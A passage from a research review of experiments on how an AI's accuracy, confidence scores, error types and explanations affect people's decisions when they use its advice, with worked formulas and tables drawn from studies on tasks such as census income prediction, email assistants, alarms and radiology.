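Bansal and colleagues propose penalising new errors during training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. They add an extra penalty, based on the same loss, for every case the old classifier got right. A larger penalty pushes the new classifier harder to get those cases right too. Developers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little drop in performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more.

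### Models below, level with and above the people they advise

Experiments on both sides of the break-even are rare partly because researchers have tended to study strong models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments used AI that was much more accurate than people, which left people little room to add anything. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, also write that most studies use assistants that outperform people. Some experiments test two accuracy levels, such as 65% and 90% in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), but these can show at most that the break-even lies between them.

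The effects near the break-even are also small. At the acceptance rates pooled in *Beyond AI advice*, raising the model's accuracy by ten points raises assisted accuracy by only about 2.5 points for someone who is right 63% of the time. To locate the break-even to within five points, researchers would have to measure the model's benefit to within about 1.3 points. That takes roughly 11,500 decisions per group if separate groups work with and without the model, or about 3,100 at each accuracy level in a two-step experiment. Both numbers rise if some people are consistently better at the task than others. Experiments of this size are feasible, since Yin and colleagues collected almost 80,000 decisions in their first speed-dating experiment.

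In the noisy-image task, the clearest test with three levels of model accuracy, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that classifiers with accuracy below, equal to or above people's own all helped. The break-even point, below which a classifier no longer helps, must therefore be lower than the accuracy of their weakest classifier, which was already less accurate than unaided people. The study also found no automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer against better evidence.

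Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, used the same task and the same three kinds of classifier to study when people switch answers. In one experiment, 60 workers alternated between blocks with and without a classifier. In another, 75 workers always answered before seeing the classifier's output. The paper models the chance of switching as depending on how sure the person is, how sure the classifier is, and which classifier the person has. It concludes that people used the classifiers' advice quite effectively. Both papers come from the same laboratory and use nearly the same design, so neither independently confirms the other.

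This model helps explain how a classifier that is less accurate than its user can still be useful. Suppose someone is sure about half of the images and right on 90% of those, and unsure about the other half and right on 40%, so they are right 65% of the time overall. The classifier is right on 60% of each half. If the person ignores it when sure and follows it when unsure, their accuracy rises to 75%. They would gain from any classifier that was right on more than 40% of the images they are unsure about. They need to know when their own answers are unreliable, but they don't need to recognise the classifier's mistakes.

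Tejeda and colleagues assume that people either keep their own answer or take the classifier's. Under that assumption, having 16 categories doesn't change the formula, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score. But having 16 categories may make wrong advice easier to reject than it is in a yes/no judgment about a stranger.

A more reliable aid also improved decisions about risky bets in Elder and colleagues' *Knowing When to Pass*, which compared AI recommendations of high and low reliability. The recommendations improved performance, and with the more reliable AI people were more accurate and better at telling good bets from bad ones. Reliability did not change how willing they were to bet overall. The payoffs encouraged risk-taking, and the recommendations were most valuable when they advised people not to bet. Participants still undervalued the recommendations.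 The comparison doesn't show at what level of reliability the benefit would disappear.

Comparing experiments that each tested a single model gives some further evidence. The table includes two experiments from earlier sections and leaves out conditions with explanations.

| Experiment | Unaided accuracy | Model accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) | 61.9% | 60% | 61% |
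| *Who Should I Trust* (2023) | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| He and colleagues | 43% | 70% | 54% |
| *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) | 53% | 80% | 67% |
| Lai and Tan | 51% | 87% | 62% |

In the first two rows, the model was about as accurate as the people, and their accuracy hardly changed. In the other three, the model was much more accurate than the people, and their accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points. The model in the first row had no detectable effect, and the one in the third seems to have raised accuracy by 11 points. If the break-even were fixed at 70%, the first should have lowered accuracy and the third should have made no difference. The unaided accuracy in the third row comes from a small pilot, but the pilot would have to have underestimated it by about 11 points for there to be no gain. The second row is consistent with a break-even either at 70% or at the people's own accuracy,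 because the model and the people were both close to 70% accurate.

An average effect of zero can hide large gains and losses. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people who saw the AI's wrong answers were significantly less accurate on those cases than people working alone, but gains on other cases offset those losses. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, the average final answer was better than the average first answer on all 12 cases the AI got right and worse on all three it got wrong.

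A model that is no more accurate than its users can still help them. The 72% in the second row comes from people who saw the AI's confidence. *Who Should I Trust* also tested three designs that estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right in each case, and changed what people saw or the order of the steps based on that estimate. With all three designs, people were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

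None of these experiments produced a curve that crosses zero, near 70% or anywhere else. The comparison across single-model experiments suggests that the break-even point is close to people's unaided accuracy, and the noisy-image experiments suggest that it is lower. However, none of the models in the table was much less accurate than its users, so the range of model accuracy where harm should appear is still largely untested for yes/no judgments about people and texts.

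## Confidence on each case compared with one overall accuracy figure

Someone who knows only that a model is right 70% of the time has no reason to trust one of its predictions more than another. A confidence score for each prediction might give them a reason. If the scores help people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, the ratio in the break-even formula (the acceptance rate for wrong advice divided by the rate for right advice) falls, and a less accurate model can help.

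### Calibration and separation

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the predictions with a score of 80% should be right. Scores separate right from wrong predictions if the right ones tend to have higher scores. A set of scores can have one of these properties without the other, as ten invented yes/no predictions show. The model is right on seven of them, and the last three columns show three sets of scores it might give.

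| Prediction | Model right? | Flat scores | Graded scores | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | yes | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | yes | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | yes | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | yes | 70% | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | yes | 70% | 50% | 99% |
| 7 | yes | 70% | 50% | 99% |
| 8 | no | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | no | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | no | 70% | 50% | 95% |

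The flat scores are perfectly calibrated, but they only repeat the overall accuracy. The graded scores are also calibrated, since all four predictions at 100% are right and so are three of the six at 50%. The inflated scores are badly calibrated, averaging about 98% for a model that is right 70% of the time. But the inflated scores are higher for every right prediction than for any wrong one.

An AUC can measure this separation. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, whereas the AUC in earlier sections compared true yeses with true nos. This AUC is 0.50 for the flat scores, 0.79 for the graded scores and 1 for the inflated scores.

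Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on every kind of case. With the flat scores, they do best by following every prediction, which gives them 70%. With the graded scores, they can follow the four certain predictions and use their own judgment on the other six, which gives them 76% on average. With the inflated scores, someone who believes the 95% scores follows every prediction and gets 70%, while someone who has learned that the predictions scored 95% are wrong can reverse those three and get all ten right. Separation therefore limits how much the scores can help, and calibration affects whether a new user can act on them without practice. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2025 experiment by Li and Steyvers, improving separation usually means changing the model or its training.

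### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use calibrated confidence scores to decide when to trust a model. Seventy-two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000.

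The experiment varied whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction or had to decide without it whether to hand over the case, and whether the model used marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This gave eight conditions with nine people in each. Participants whose model lacked marital status knew this, but leaving it out only lowered the model's accuracy on test data from 84% to 83%.

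Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, giving their own answer first and learning the right answer after each case. Zhang and colleagues chose eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% to 90–100%. This gave participants many more uncertain predictions than the model would normally make and lowered its accuracy to 75%. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time.

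People who saw confidence scores switched to the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally often in every confidence band. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference, though people may have trusted the model slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. The pattern was the same for people who couldn't see the prediction. Leaving marital status out of the model had no significant effect on switching.

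People's trust thus followed the model's reliability more closely, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were often hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

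People were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so unless they could tell from the case itself that a prediction was wrong, their best strategy was to follow the model every time, whatever its confidence. The confidence scores could help only if they led people to do this more often. Suppose that on some cases people were right 80% of the time and the model 95%, and that the scores raised people's acceptance of its advice on those cases from 40% to 80%. Their accuracy there would rise by six percentage points, but such cases were only a fifth of the total, so overall accuracy would rise by 1.2 points. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a gain that small.

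The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a local explanation, a bar chart showing how much each fact had pushed a single prediction above or below $50,000. Nine new participants, who were right 63% of the time without the model, used the chart with the same 75%-accurate model. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen only predictions.

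People with the chart switched about as often as those with only the prediction (p = 0.66), and no more often when the model was confident than when it wasn't. Their final accuracy was lower, but not significantly. They could have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means an uncertain prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning instead checked whether the most important facts looked sensible. Marital status often looked sensible even when the model was unsure. This result is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because only nine people saw the chart and they were recruited separately from the comparison groups. Larger experiments on explanations give a better test.

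### When people see both kinds of information

Users may see a model's stated accuracy, its confidence scores and its results together. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) varied all three in an experiment with 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants again predicted speed-dating outcomes in two blocks of 20 cases, giving a first answer before they saw each of the model's predictions. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Its observed accuracy in the first block, which participants learned at the end of that block, was 55% or 95%. Its confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%.

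In the second block, everyone saw the same 20 predictions, of which 16 were right, but the confidence scores still differed. After each case, participants rated how likely the model's prediction was to be right. The next table shows how far the groups differed in this block, measured with Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.

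| Comparison | Belief that the predictions were right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher model confidence made people believe the predictions more, but it had no detectable effect on how often people followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. Observed accuracy had the largest effect on both following and trust, even though it was based on only 20 cases. A higher stated accuracy made people switch to the model's prediction more often only if the model had also done well in the first block. In that block, before anyone knew the model's results, higher confidence may have made people follow the model slightly more, but the evidence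 was weak.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. They also think the effect on belief may be partly anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Participants rated their belief between 0 and 1 just after seeing a confidence score on the same scale.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants did act on the model's confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that confidence matters more when people have no other information about the model's performance. That explanation doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' experiment well, because participants learned after every case whether the model was right and saw its overall score on the last ten practice cases.

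The range of scores may be a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare one prediction with another. Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only high scores or only low ones, so the main comparison shows how people respond to a model that is generally more confident, not whether they can use differences in confidence to choose between predictions.

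Some of the confidence scores were also badly calibrated, such as those above 80% for a model that was right on 11 of 20 cases. Participants had good reason to discount these scores once they knew the model's results. But confidence affected switching about as much when the model had been right on 55% of cases as when it had been right on 95% (p = 0.71 for the difference in Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis), so there is no sign that participants discounted the inflated scores more than the others.

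An AI's general level of confidence can affect decisions in other settings. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an underconfident AI improved people's accuracy significantly less than a well-calibrated one did, largely because people used less of its advice. People may also resist a confident prediction because of what it implies, as Loconte and colleagues found with accusations of lying.

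### A less accurate model that helps as much

Li and Steyvers varied an AI's "metacognitive sensitivity", their term for how well its confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones, while keeping its accuracy at 66% for four of the five groups. The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They rated their own confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 animations.

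Their theory starts from a person who knows how likely their own answer is to be right and how likely the AI is to be right at each level of confidence. This person should follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, and keep their own answer otherwise. The confidence at which the two are equally likely to be right is the switch point. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the person's unaided accuracy, q+ the share of the AI's right predictions that fall below the switch point, and q− the share of its wrong predictions that do. If the person is equally sure of every answer, then:

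assisted accuracy = a(1 − q+) + h[a × q+ + (1 − a)q−]

The first part covers the cases where the person follows the AI and it is right, and the second covers the cases where they rely on themselves. To calculate q+ and q−, Li and Steyvers assume that confidence scores, converted to a log-odds scale, form one bell curve for right predictions and another for wrong ones. When the curves are further apart, a larger share of wrong predictions and a smaller share of right ones fall below the switch point.

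For an AI that is right 55% of the time with an AUC of 0.99, and a person who is right 57% of the time, about 5% of the AI's correct predictions and 95% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. The person follows the AI above that point, which gives the right answer on 52% of all cases. They use their own judgment on the other 46% and are right on 57% of those, which adds another 26 percentage points. Their assisted accuracy is 78%, far above what either would achieve alone.

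The last column of the next table applies the formula to each group's unaided accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUC for right and wrong predictions | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Predicted assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

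With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, the accuracy of people using it rose from 67% to 78% as its confidence became more informative. People whose AI was 55% accurate also reached 78%, significantly better than each of the three groups whose AI was 66% accurate but had less informative confidence. The predictions are close to the results, although real people don't know exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy.

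This is strong evidence against a fixed accuracy threshold. All five AIs were below the 70% break-even point from automation research, yet each raised people's accuracy, by 10 to 25 points. The break-even formula also implies that someone who is right 57% of the time, and who accepts 95% of an AI's right advice but only 5% of its wrong advice, would gain from an AI that is right only about 7% of the time, provided they kept accepting advice at those rates.

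However, each group had only 21 to 23 people. The averages for the two groups at 78% could differ by about five points in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the two AIs are equally useful. The task also favoured the theory. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so cases where the AI was unsure were probably not much harder for people than the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants.

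The choice of four colours also matters. In a yes/no task, if an AI with 55% accuracy had an AUC of 0.99, its low confidence would reliably mark its mistakes, and reversing those predictions would make it almost perfect. If reversing predictions couldn't improve its accuracy, the best it could do is be certain about 10% of cases and no better than a coin flip on the rest, which gives an AUC of only 0.59. Someone who is right 63% of the time on every kind of case would reach about 67% accuracy by following only the certain predictions.

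Informative confidence can still make up for lower accuracy in yes/no tasks, but by less. The same person would reach about 70% accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time and has the most informative scores possible. They would do as well by always following an AI that is right 70% of the time and gives every case the same score. Someone whose yes/no answers are no better than chance gains nothing from the scores, because they should follow the AI every time. The answers of Lai and Tan's participants, who judged hotel reviews, were close to chance.

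Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and separation. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones generally had better separation (a correlation of 0.84).

Even well-calibrated scores can be hard to combine with one's own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this with 703 people and a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and then saw an AI's calibrated estimate of the chance that it was red. The researchers use "alignment" to mean that a red card is more likely when both the player and the AI are more confident in red. They varied alignment by skewing which cards players saw.

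In the group with the worst alignment, the chance of red could be up to 20 points lower when the player and the AI were both more confident. Among players who first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the better guess at least 15 points more often. Adjusting the AI's scores to improve alignment also helped, but only by about two points. A later paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), shows mathematically that perfect alignment also makes it more efficient to learn the best way of using an AI's advice.

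### How finely to report a model's performance

A third option, between an overall accuracy figure and a score for each prediction, is to report how accurate the model has been on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues compared all three in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). They asked 272 people on Prolific to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a model that was right on 80% of the cases. They grouped similar cases by training a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict where the model would make mistakes. Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 more, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

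| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Showing the overall figure with the prediction made almost no difference. People with confidence scores did 3.5 points better than those with only the prediction, but the statistical significance of this difference is borderline. Behzad and colleagues tested differences in accuracy only against the group without AI.

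These people may have gained more from confidence scores than Zhang and colleagues' participants because they were already almost as accurate as the model. Someone that accurate is more likely to have a better answer than the model when it is unsure. The larger groups also made a small gain easier to detect.

Confidence scores changed which of the model's mistakes people followed. Behzad and colleagues chose the model's eight errors so that four had low scores and four had misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw confidence scores had about 40% lower odds of following an error with a low score, but almost three times the odds of following one with a high score. People who saw the model's accuracy on similar cases showed the same pattern. Behzad and colleagues think showing this accuracy calibrated trust slightly better, but its effect did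 not differ significantly from that of confidence scores on either kind of error.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report both expected overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific persons on whom the system is meant to be used, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Developers can estimate accuracy for specific persons from accuracy on similar cases, but the estimate depends on how well they can identify the relevant groups. Behzad and colleagues' tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the model would be right.

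A language model's uncertainty can also be shown for parts of a single answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, or each word. Word-by-word highlighting made people agree with the AI more. Scores for the whole answer or for each step instead made people less confident in their own answers, and step scores also led them to check other sources less. None of the three reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard for people to correct the AI even when they knew where it was unsure.

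## False alarms and misses at the same overall accuracy

Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the right answer is "yes" in 20 of 100 cases. Model A predicts "yes" for 10 of those 20 and for none of the other 80. Model B predicts "yes" for all 20 and for 10 of the other 80. Each makes ten mistakes, but all of A's are misses and all of B's are false alarms.

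| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 67% |

Developers can often shift the balance between false alarms and misses by moving the threshold, the score above which a model predicts "yes". *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI for breast cancer screening, reports that a higher threshold for a tool called Transpara meant fewer false alarms but more missed cancers.

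Which balance is better depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss does as much harm as five false alarms, A's mistakes do five times as much harm as B's. In criminal justice, a false alarm can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended, and the false alarm rate can differ by race.

Even if all mistakes are equally harmful, the two models may not help a person equally, because people may accept "yes" predictions more or less readily than "no" predictions. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Each model then disagrees with their first answer in 26 of the 100 cases and is right in 18 of those. The person gains the same from both models if they accept "yes" and "no" predictions equally often.

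| "Yes" predictions accepted | "No" predictions accepted | Assisted accuracy with A | Assisted accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 20% | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 85% | 88% |
| 0% | 100% | 88% | 94% |

In the second row, the person accepts so many of B's false alarms that they gain almost nothing. In the last row, they accept every "no" from B, because those are always right, and use their own judgment when B predicts "yes". In those cases they are right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for B. A's "yes" is always right and its "no" is right 89% of the time, so the person does best by copying A and reaches 90%.

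People seem to treat a model's positive and negative predictions differently in some tasks. For example, Loconte and colleagues' participants resisted an AI's predictions that someone was lying more than its predictions that someone was honest.

### Which mistakes people accept

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to a calendar. If the assistant missed a request, users had to enter the date and time themselves. The researchers set the accuracy of both versions at 50% to disappoint people, who had expected about 75% in a pretest.

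The main experiment had 400 participants, of whom 325 passed the attention checks. Each participant handled 20 emails with one version of the assistant. They then estimated how well it had worked and answered five questions about acceptance, such as whether they would use it and whether they found it annoying.

| | Version with few misses | Version with few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
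| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| Recall | 71% | 38% |
| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Accuracy as users estimated it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance, from 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People preferred the version with few misses. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite, because many practitioners believe that false alarms annoy users more. They suggest that users can easily ignore a false highlight, but a missed request forces them to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand.

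Two details of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference. The scale for estimating accuracy ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", which sounds more like a question about recall than accuracy. Among people who used the version with few misses, the average answer matched its recall almost exactly. Judging by the counts in the table, that version's emails also contained only seven real requests, compared with 13 for the version with more misses. People may have liked the version with more misses less partly because they had more meetings to schedule.

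The researchers also tested three ways of preparing people for an imperfect assistant: a gauge showing its 50% accuracy, an explanation of its decisions on four example sentences, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. In a preliminary study with 150 people, those who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of 68% on average, which was lower than the 79% expected by those who didn't see it but still well above the stated 50%.

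In the main experiment, preparation raised acceptance only for the version that missed many requests. Its average acceptance was 5.23 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 4.56 among those who had seen none. Acceptance of the other version was slightly lower after preparation, but not significantly. This makes sense if preparation mainly softens disappointment, since the version with few misses had roughly met people's expectations. The unprepared groups had only 23 and 21 people, though, and the researchers split the results by version after finding no significant effect overall.

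Preparation had no significant effect on how accurately or quickly people handled the emails. Kocielnik and colleagues don't compare accuracy between the two versions, so their experiment shows which mistakes people would rather accept, but not which ones lead to worse decisions.

An earlier survey suggests that these preferences depend on what a system does with its predictions. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, asked 50 people about four imaginary applications. One tracked the electricity use of household appliances and another located colleagues at work. The other two were burglar alarms that recognised strangers; one texted the owner and the other called the police. For each application, participants read up to 16 scenarios that combined four levels of precision with four levels of recall, from 50% to 100%, and rated whether the accuracy was acceptable. The scenarios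 described accuracy with counts, such as a system correctly reporting eight of ten uses of a clothes dryer.

Kay and colleagues then estimated how much weight people gave to precision, using this score:

score = precision^w × recall^(1 − w)

If w is 0, only recall matters, and if w is 1, only precision does. At 0.5, both count equally.

| Application | Weight on precision (w) |
|---|---|
| Alarm that sends a text message | 0.36 |
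| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| Location tracker | 0.49 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

People cared more about precision when a false alarm would bring the police than when it would only send a text message. But even for the police alarm, the evidence that they valued precision above recall is weak.

At the text alarm's weight, model A from the start of this section scores 0.64 and model B scores 0.86. At the police alarm's weight, the gap narrows, with model A at 0.72 and model B at 0.81. Model A would score higher only if w were above 0.63, which is higher than in any of the four applications. Each of the two email assistants had a precision equal to the other's recall, so people who weighted both equally would have given them the same score. People preferred the version with few misses, as the formula predicts when w is below 0.5.

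A hypothetical scenario may not reveal how people react to mistakes they experience. Kay and colleagues tested this with 22 people who rated both real and imaginary weather forecasts for Seattle. With the real forecasts they used, people were less sensitive to differences in accuracy and more satisfied with a given level of accuracy than with the imaginary ones. They again leaned towards recall (w was 0.46), and 88% thought unexpected rain was worse than rain that was forecast but didn't come.

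### Which mistakes lead to wrong decisions

Experiments on alarms measured performance instead of acceptance. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues with the gauge and the drifting target, 40 of the 80 trials contained a failure. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials. One sounded on 72 trials, 32 of which were false alarms. The other sounded on eight trials and missed 32 failures.

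False alarms impaired students' detection of failures more than misses did. Dixon and colleagues measured detection with d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for someone who can't tell failures from normal readings and rises as they get better at it. The d′ was 3.03 for students without an alarm, 2.61 for those whose alarm missed failures and 2.04 for those whose alarm gave false alarms. Only the last group did significantly worse than the students without an alarm.

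Students followed 35% of the false alarms but overlooked only 5% of the failures that the other alarm missed. Based on these rates and their responses on the remaining trials, they were right about 82% of the time with the alarm prone to false alarms and 89% with the one prone to misses. Judging by the unaided d′, students without an alarm would have been right about 93% of the time, assuming they favoured neither answer. For people with that unaided accuracy, the break-even formula predicts that any alarm that is right 60% of the time will lower their accuracy, unless they accept its right advice about ten times as often as its wrong advice.

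False alarms may also have hurt performance on the other task more than misses did. Students with the false alarms held the target less steadily than those whose alarm missed failures, but the difference wasn't significant. They also did worse on this task than students with a perfect alarm, even on trials where their alarm correctly stayed silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they didn't need to watch the gauge until it sounded, but apparently they watched it anyway.

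Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert and "reliance" to mean trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, but Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both.

However, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better when more of the alerts' errors were false alarms. Student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, with alerts that were right about 75% of the time. One group of 12 had equal numbers of misses and false alarms, while another 12 had four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group was much better at detecting possible collisions (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and steered more accurately.

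Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of this improvement. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways, and the second group's alerts distinguished conflicts from safe passes slightly better. The second group also had far fewer false alarms than Dixon and colleagues' students, and about 70% of its alerts were right, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn that their result may not hold for systems in which most alerts are false.

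False alarms may have done so much harm in the gauge experiment, but bothered users of the email assistant less, because they took more effort to check. An email user can dismiss a false highlight by reading one sentence. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had to work out the value on a deliberately awkward gauge and compare it with a safe range that changed on every trial, while the target kept drifting. Misses were more of a burden in the email task because users then had to schedule the meeting by hand, whereas the students only had to press a button.

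A mistake can also affect people's trust only if they notice it. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after each trial, so students learned about both kinds of error. Participants in the email study had to handle every message, so they probably noticed many of the missed requests. Someone who used such an assistant to decide which emails to open might never see the requests it missed. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a film recommender, whose users see every bad suggestion but not the good films it leaves out. A system with many misses could therefore be popular and still lead to worse decisions.

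### Radiologists with wrong AI results

Both kinds of error can mislead radiologists. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had made up. These results were wrong on 12 X-rays, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". The next table covers only those 12.

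| What radiologists had | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, not saved in the patient's file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, saved in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, saved, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Saving the result made radiologists follow significantly more false alarms, perhaps because they didn't want a record of having overruled the AI. Radiologists missed fewer cancers with the boxes, even though the AI drew no box on the cancers it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for the ones where the AI missed a cancer. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped.

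These figures don't show which kind of error is more harmful. When the AI results were saved without a box, the AI's misses raised the radiologists' error rate by about 30 percentage points and its false alarms raised it by about 35. But without AI, the radiologists had made almost no errors on the X-rays where the AI missed cancer, and errors on about half of those where it gave a false alarm. The analysis also included only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers comes from about 20 decisions. The radiologists were more accurate with the AI when it was right, so the harm on these 12 X-rays doesn't mean the AI was harmful overall.

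In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed about 70% of the AI's misses and between 70% and 76% of its false alarms (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Their AUC still rose from 0.69 to 0.90 with the AI's help. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists often overruled both kinds of error, with at least five of the seven correcting the AI on 52 missed fractures and 24 false alarms. These counts also depend on how often the AI made each kind of error, so they don't show which kind was easier to catch.

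In all three radiology studies, the misses and false alarms occurred on different images, which may have differed in difficulty. A fairer test would use one model at two thresholds that give the same overall accuracy, randomly assign each radiologist to one of them, and compare the radiologists' decisions on the same images.

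## Explanations added to models of different accuracy

An explanation gives people something to check against the case, unlike a confidence score. The table lists the main kinds of explanation that researchers have tested and illustrates them with invented examples.

| Kind of explanation | What a user might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | A beer review with "flat" and "stale" shaded, because they pushed the prediction towards "negative" |
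| Feature weights | A bar chart in which a degree pushes the prediction towards a high income and part-time work pushes it the other way |
| Similar examples | Two people with similar records, with the model's prediction and the true income for each |
| Rules | "If married and has a degree, predict a high income", whatever the other facts are |
| Concepts | A list of features the model has detected in a photo of a bird, such as "striped chest", from which it calculates the species |

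Developers build concept-based models around the concepts from the start. They usually add the other kinds of explanation to a finished model, and explanations added afterward can look plausible without matching how the model works.

People who favour explanations hope that a bad reason will alert users to a bad prediction. Sceptics suspect that almost any reason makes a prediction more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. If explanations raise the acceptance rate r equally for right and wrong advice, assisted accuracy is still h + r(a − h), where a is the model's accuracy and h is the person's own. Raising r by 20 percentage points then moves assisted accuracy a fifth of the way from h towards a, which lowers it if the model is less accurate than the person.

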